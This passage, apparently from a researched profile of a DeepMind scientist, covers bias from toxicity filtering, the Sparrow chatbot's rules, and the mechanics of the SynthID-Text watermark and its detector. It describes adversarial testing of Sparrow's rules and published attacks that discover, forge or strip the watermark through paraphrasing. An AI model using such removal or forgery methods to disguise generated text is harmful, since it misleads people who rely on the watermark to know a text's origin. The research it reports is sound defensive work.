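The training filter had this effect. The classifier tends to associate the names of minority groups with toxicity, because those names often appear in abuse, so the filter also removed harmless text about these groups. Welbl and colleagues measured the damage by how well the model predicted different kinds of text. Before filtering, it predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well. Afterwards it was worse at both, especially text about women. Of the ethnic groups tested, the model had been best at predicting text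 about Hispanic Americans, and its predictions of this text worsened most. Filtering also worsened its predictions of African-American English more than those of white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), published five months earlier, had also found that detoxification made models worse at understanding and continuing African-American English.

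The output filter seemed to avoid this problem, since it reduced prediction quality only slightly and by similar amounts for every group. But Welbl and colleagues proved that this measure can miss serious bias. If a filter accepts at least a share ε of texts, each n tokens long, the average loss per token can rise by at most

−(ln ε)/n

For example, a filter that rejects half of all 100-token texts can raise the loss by no more than 0.007 per token, even if it rejects every text about women. So although a large rise for one group is evidence of bias, a filter can be biased without causing one.

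More recent methods still give uneven results. *UniDetox* (2025) uses text generated from one model to detoxify others, and it had the best results on three models with about seven billion parameters each. Several rival methods, including DExperts, varied considerably in effectiveness between models. Instructing a model to be safe had little effect on one of the three and failed on the others.

### Measuring harm more carefully

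In December 2021, *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gopher, a large DeepMind language model. Dathathri was one of the paper's 80 authors. The team's analysis of Gopher revealed weaknesses in the tests for harmful text, which Rauh, Mellor and colleagues examined in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022). Maribeth Rauh was that paper's corresponding author, and Dathathri was seventh of its twelve authors.

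They proposed six matters that the designer of a test should settle:

- what exactly counts as the harm;
- whether the harm lies in how a text portrays people, in who receives resources such as loans, or in how well the model works for different groups;
- whether one output is harmful alone or only many together;
- the context, including the surrounding text, the application and the culture;
- who is harmed: the people described, the reader, the apparent author or society;
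- which demographic groups the test covers.

The third matters because some harms show up only across many answers. "He was a doctor" is harmless, but a model that nearly always makes doctors male is biased. Context can also change whether a sentence seems toxic. "They should all be killed" looks toxic alone, but not after a sentence about faulty experiments.

Rauh and colleagues applied the list to 17 existing tests. Only four covered harm from single outputs, most used short texts, and none directly measured whether a model led to unfair allocation of resources. The list helps expose such gaps but does not measure how harmful a model is.

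### Sparrow, a dialogue agent with rules

Sparrow was a research chatbot that answered factual questions and could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes its 23 rules, written in plain English, such as "Do not offer financial advice". These resemble specifications, but people judged whether Sparrow followed them, and nobody could prove that it did. The paper's contribution statement lists eleven people who worked on exploratory experiments, including Dathathri, Uesato and Huang.

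The team started from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, and collected two kinds of human feedback. People chose the best of several replies in one task and tried to make the model break a specific rule in the other. The team trained separate models to predict these judgements, then used the predictions as rewards in further training. The finished system wrote eight candidate replies, half of them with search results, and chose the one with the best predicted rating.

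When people tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. When it cited evidence, raters judged its answer plausible and supported by that evidence 78% of the time, compared with 61% for the original model when it had to search every time. A supported answer can still be false if the source is wrong. In a smaller check on ordinary conversations, the authors rated about 80% of Sparrow's answers as true or mostly true.

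Specific rules worked better than a general ban on harmful statements. People agreed more often on whether a reply had broken a specific rule, and classifiers trained on the rules were more accurate. But when people looked for harm in general, they found kinds that the rules did not cover in at least 19 of 566 conversations.

The 8% figure was an average, and training brought no improvement on the rules about stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, or medical and legal advice. One likely reason is that the team had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters from distressing material. Sparrow also relied more on stereotypes than the original model when questions were ambiguous. The rules applied to individual replies, so they could not prevent biases that appear only across many replies.

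With Welbl, Huang and 20 others, Dathathri also co-authored a study of AI-written radiology reports, *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models in radiology report generation* (Tanno, Barrett et al., 2023).

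## What was Dathathri's part in SynthID-Text, and what is the present role?

Dathathri led the SynthID-Text project with Pushmeet Kohli, according to the Google DeepMind post *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, which announced the watermark on 14 May 2024. Kohli, who also co-authored the papers on temporal specifications and on certifying ordinary networks, is a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, so Dathathri probably directed the research from day to day. In October 2024 the team published the method in *Nature* as "Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs", with Dathathri as first author, followed by Abigail See, Sumedh Ghaisas, Po-Sen Huang and Rob McAdam.

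The project grew out of DeepMind's earlier work on language models, since the post thanks Huang and Johannes Welbl for helping to start it. It credits Huang, Welbl, See, Ghaisas, McAdam and Vandana Bachani with "key research and engineering contributions", in an alphabetical list that doesn't specify who did what. Six more people worked on building the watermark into Google's products, and nine gave technical advice, among them Ilia Shumailov, who later wrote another watermarking paper with Dathathri. See came to DeepMind after a Stanford doctorate on text generation, according to a June 2025 workshop programme from the University of Edinburgh, where See spoke about SynthID-Text. Sven Gowal led the work on video with Kohli and is also the lead author on SynthID's image watermark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that this watermark had marked over ten billion images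 and video frames by October 2025.

Text is harder to watermark than images. Software can invisibly adjust the shades of an image's many pixels, but there are few ways to change a sentence without changing its meaning (Axios, *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). SynthID-Text therefore adds its watermark as the model chooses each token.

This approach predates the work of Dathathri's team. A *Nature* editorial, which opens the University of Maryland's *AI watermarking must be watertight to be effective*, traces it to a 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and to later work by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at Maryland. Kirchenbauer's method uses a secret key to sort the possible next tokens into "green" and "red", then makes the green ones more likely. The new elements in SynthID-Text were its tournament method of choosing tokens and a test on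 a product with millions of users.

### How the tournament works

The language model computes its probabilities as usual. SynthID-Text then draws several candidate tokens from them and lets the candidates compete in pairs. In each round, every possible token has a score of 0 or 1, which depends on a secret key, the round, the token itself and the few tokens just before it. These scores are *pseudo-random*, meaning they look random but anyone with the key can recompute them. The token with the higher score wins each match, and a coin flip settles ties.

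The opening "The soup was", which served as the example for PPLM, works here too. The probabilities and scores are again invented.

| Next token | Language model | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Chance of winning after round 1 | Chance of winning after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 50% | 0 | 1 | 25% | 36% |
| plain | 30% | 1 | 0 | 45% | 20% |
| delicious | 20% | 1 | 1 | 30% | 44% |

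A tournament with two rounds needs four candidates. Suppose that the draw gives "cold", "delicious", "plain" and "cold" again.

1. In round 1, "delicious" beats "cold" by 1 to 0, and "plain" beats the other "cold" by 1 to 0.
2. In round 2, "delicious" beats "plain" by 1 to 0.
3. The program writes "delicious".

The last two columns of the table give the chances over all possible draws. "Cold" can survive round 1 only if both candidates in its match are "cold", which happens 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time. In general, a round changes a token's probability from p(x) to

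p′(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − G)

where g(x) is the token's score and G is the total probability of all tokens that score 1. With this formula a program can apply each round directly to the probabilities. That matters because the number of candidates doubles with every round, and a tournament of 30 rounds would need more than a billion.

For this key and this opening, the probability of "delicious" rises from 20% to 44%. With another key it might fall. Each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so g(x) and G both average one half, and the changes cancel out across all keys. Such a watermark is *non-distortionary* in the sense that each token keeps, on average, the probability that the language model gave it.

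The cancelling would fail if the same few words recurred in one response, because the scores after them would favor the same token each time. SynthID-Text therefore stores the contexts it has already used and leaves out the watermark when one recurs. It also has a *distortionary* mode, which gives up a little text quality for a stronger watermark, according to Nature Asia.

### Why predictable text carries little signal

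In unmarked text, a token scores 1 half the time. When two different candidates compete in round 1, the winner scores 0 only if both do, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The winner therefore scores 1 with probability 0.75, and this excess over 0.5 is the watermark.

If both candidates are the same token, there is nothing to choose between, and the winner scores 1 only half the time. The average score in round 1 is therefore

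0.75 − 0.25 × C

where C is the probability that two draws from the model give the same token. For the soup, C is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and the average score is 0.655. If the model is 99% sure of the next token, the average drops to about 0.505, almost the same as in unmarked text. Later rounds also carry less signal than earlier ones, because the survivors of round 1 are more alike than the original candidates. In the soup example the average falls from 0.655 in round 1 to 0.642 in round 2.

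The watermark is therefore weakest where a response has only one good wording. Google DeepMind gives the examples of naming the capital of France and reciting a Wordsworth poem. Essays and scripts give the model more choice of words, so their watermark is stronger.

Other researchers have since tried to adapt the tournament to how predictable the next word is. *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) describes LUNA, which estimates this from the surrounding grammar and varies the number of rounds accordingly. A detector can work out the number of rounds for each word from the text alone. The paper also considers using the language model's own uncertainty, but then the detector has to run a language model.

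### How detection works

The detector needs the text and the secret key, but not the language model. It recomputes each token's score in every round and averages the scores. An average near 0.5 suggests unmarked text, and a clearly higher one suggests watermarked text.

How much higher it must be depends on the length of the text. For N tokens whose scores add up to S, a standard measure of the surprise is

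Z = (S − Nμ₀) / (σ₀√N)

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of a token's score in unmarked text. For a single round, both are 0.5. Suppose that every token in a response is as open as the one after "The soup was", so that the average score is 0.655. With 20 tokens, Z is about 1.4, which is unremarkable. With 200 tokens it is about 4.4, a level that fewer than one in 100,000 unmarked texts would reach by chance. But 200 tokens of which the model was 99% sure would give a Z of only about 0.1.

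With more rounds, the detector gets more evidence from each token. According to Google DeepMind's product page, the detector needs a minimum of about three sentences, and its accuracy improves with length.

A plain average gives every round the same weight, although the early rounds carry more evidence. *TextSeal* (2026), which introduces a rival watermark, therefore tests SynthID-Text with a weighted average. SynthID-Text also has a Bayesian detector, which learns from examples of marked and unmarked text. It can detect more marked text, but it needs training data, and its false-alarm rate is harder to guarantee.

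### The test on Gemini users

Google had already added the watermark to the Gemini app and website in May 2024. For the *Nature* paper, Dathathri and colleagues checked whether it made the text worse, using nearly 20 million Gemini responses and direct user feedback on them. The results suggested that the non-distortionary mode did not reduce quality, as did standard benchmarks and side-by-side comparisons by human raters.

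The live test's main strength is its size, since even a small average drop in satisfaction would probably show up among so many responses. It is weaker evidence about rare or subtle faults, because users may not notice or report them.

The team also compared detection on several publicly available models, and SynthID-Text did better than existing methods. It added negligible computation, according to Nature Asia. Use in a product required this, and PPLM was much too slow to qualify. The tournament also works with *speculative sampling*, a common way to speed up large models in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them.

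Google released the code at the same time as the paper. Kohli told *MIT Technology Review* that other developers could now detect whether text had "come from their own [LLMs]", according to Euronews (2024). A detector finds only the watermark whose key it holds, so it cannot identify text from a company that adds no watermark, or from a downloaded model whose user has switched the watermark off. A negative result therefore does not show that a person wrote the text.

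### Editing, forgery and removal

Google DeepMind wrote in the announcement that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet" and was not built to directly stop determined attackers. The mark survives cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. An outside expert commenting on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain also named editing and paraphrasing as the main obstacles to wide adoption, but said that techniques like SynthID fit the transparency duties in the EU's AI law.

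This weakness comes from how tokens are scored. Each score depends on the token and the four before it, so changing one token also changes the scores of the next four. If an editor keeps 80% of the tokens, scattered evenly, only about a third of the scores stay the same (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

In December 2024, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev of ETH Zurich tested the watermark against adversaries in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. They examined three risks, using an open model with 7 billion parameters and the published settings.

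- **Discovery.** An outsider can find out that a model uses the watermark by querying it, because the same preceding words always tilt the choice in the same direction. The team found no reliable sign of a mark in the version of Gemini that Google offers to programmers, which agrees with Google's statement that only the app and website had one.
- **Forgery.** Someone might imitate the mark to make harmful text look like Google's. This succeeded in 4% of attempts, compared with more than 80% for leading older watermarks. With three times as many queries it rose to 15%, though the forgeries left traces that a separate test could often find.
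- **Removal.** Ordinary paraphrasing software removed the mark in over 90% of attempts while keeping the meaning. The older watermarks held up much better against the same software.

The results on forgery and removal have a common cause, which is that tying each score to more of the preceding words makes the pattern harder to learn and imitate but easier to break by rewriting. The *Nature* paper's supplement had already reported that paraphrasing lowered the AUC to 0.7 for texts of 1,000 tokens, where guessing scores 0.5. Jovanović and colleagues, who allowed one false alarm in a thousand, argue that such an average understates the problem because a detector in real use must keep false alarms very rare.

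A detected SynthID-Text watermark is therefore fairly good evidence of a text's origin, but the tool cannot catch people who want to hide their use of AI. It is better suited to labelling ordinary output, or to keeping a company's own generated text out of its training data, than to catching a student who knows about paraphrasing tools.

A more theoretical criticism followed at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. In *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, Omidi, Dong and Wang proved that detection by the plain average becomes vulnerable as the number of rounds grows, and they write that their attack can "completely break" the system. The weakness is plausible because late rounds of the tournament add almost as much noise as early ones but much less signal. A weighted average should suffer less because it discounts the late rounds.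 Still, in May 2026 *TextSeal* called SynthID-Text the state of the art among watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities and allow varied responses.

### When unmarked text picks up the mark

Dathathri then advised on a study of the opposite error, in which a detector finds a watermark in text that no watermarked model wrote. Khachaturov, Mullins and colleagues (2025) asked in *Watermarking Needs Input Repetition Masking* what happens when someone reads watermarked text and repeats parts of it. David Khachaturov of the University of Cambridge ran all the experiments, while Dathathri and Shumailov took part "purely in advisory capacity", according to the contribution statement.

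The error arises, for example, when a person copies a sentence from a watermarked chatbot. The copied tokens follow the same preceding words as before, so they get the same high scores. The researchers call this effect *mimicry*. Repeating shorter phrases produces a weaker version of it.

The researchers had a watermarked model converse with an unmarked one, then ran a watermark detector on the unmarked model's replies. The detector was set to raise false alarms on 1% of texts. They tested the watermarks of Kirchenbauer and Aaronson, not SynthID-Text. In one pairing of small open models, the detector, counting five replies together, flagged 18.2% of the unmarked model's output under Kirchenbauer's method and 6.0% under Aaronson's. When the unmarked model was OpenAI's more capable GPT-4o, the rate was 0.9 to 2.5%, depending on the settings. The researchers suggest that larger models copy less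 from the prompt, so mimicry may matter little for the strongest chatbots.

The evidence about people is more indirect, because it involved no watermark. Khachaturov and colleagues ran long public conversations between people and chatbots through Binoculars, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. As the conversations went on, the program rated more of the people's writing as machine-made. The researchers caution that the datasets may be unreliable and that short exchanges may not have this effect. The study shows that a person's writing can come to resemble a chatbot's, but it did not measure how often a watermark detector would wrongly flag human writing.

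The proposed remedy is to ignore any phrase that already appeared in the prompt, which removed the false marks in the researchers' test. SynthID-Text already does something similar by skipping contexts that recur within its own output. But the detector would need the prompt, which a teacher or editor with a finished text usually does not have. The other suggestions are a stricter threshold, which would miss more marked text, and scores that depend on longer runs of words, which would make the mark easier to remove by editing.

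### Public statements and the present role

Dathathri presented SynthID-Text in an online talk for BuzzRobot, a community that hosts discussions of AI research. According to the announcement, BuzzRobot's *SynthID-Text*, the talk would cover the live experiment and the method's use with speculative sampling. The abstract describes watermarking as a way to "limit accidental or deliberate misuse" and attributes its slow adoption to strict demands on quality, detection and speed. Kohli spoke for the project in the press when Google released the code. The "silver bullet" remark comes from the company's post, not from Dathathri.

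Dathathri's personal homepage describes the work as "designing reliable efficient autonomous systems" and gives the title of research scientist at DeepMind. The page is undated, is marked incomplete and lists no paper after 2020, so it is poor evidence of the current position. The BuzzRobot announcement gives the same title, at Google DeepMind. It is also undated, but its description of the Gemini experiment suggests the talk took place around the time of the *Nature* paper or later.

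The most recent dated evidence of Dathathri's employer is the mimicry paper of April 2025, which lists Google DeepMind. Dathathri was most likely still a research scientist then, but may have changed position in the 20 months to December 2026.
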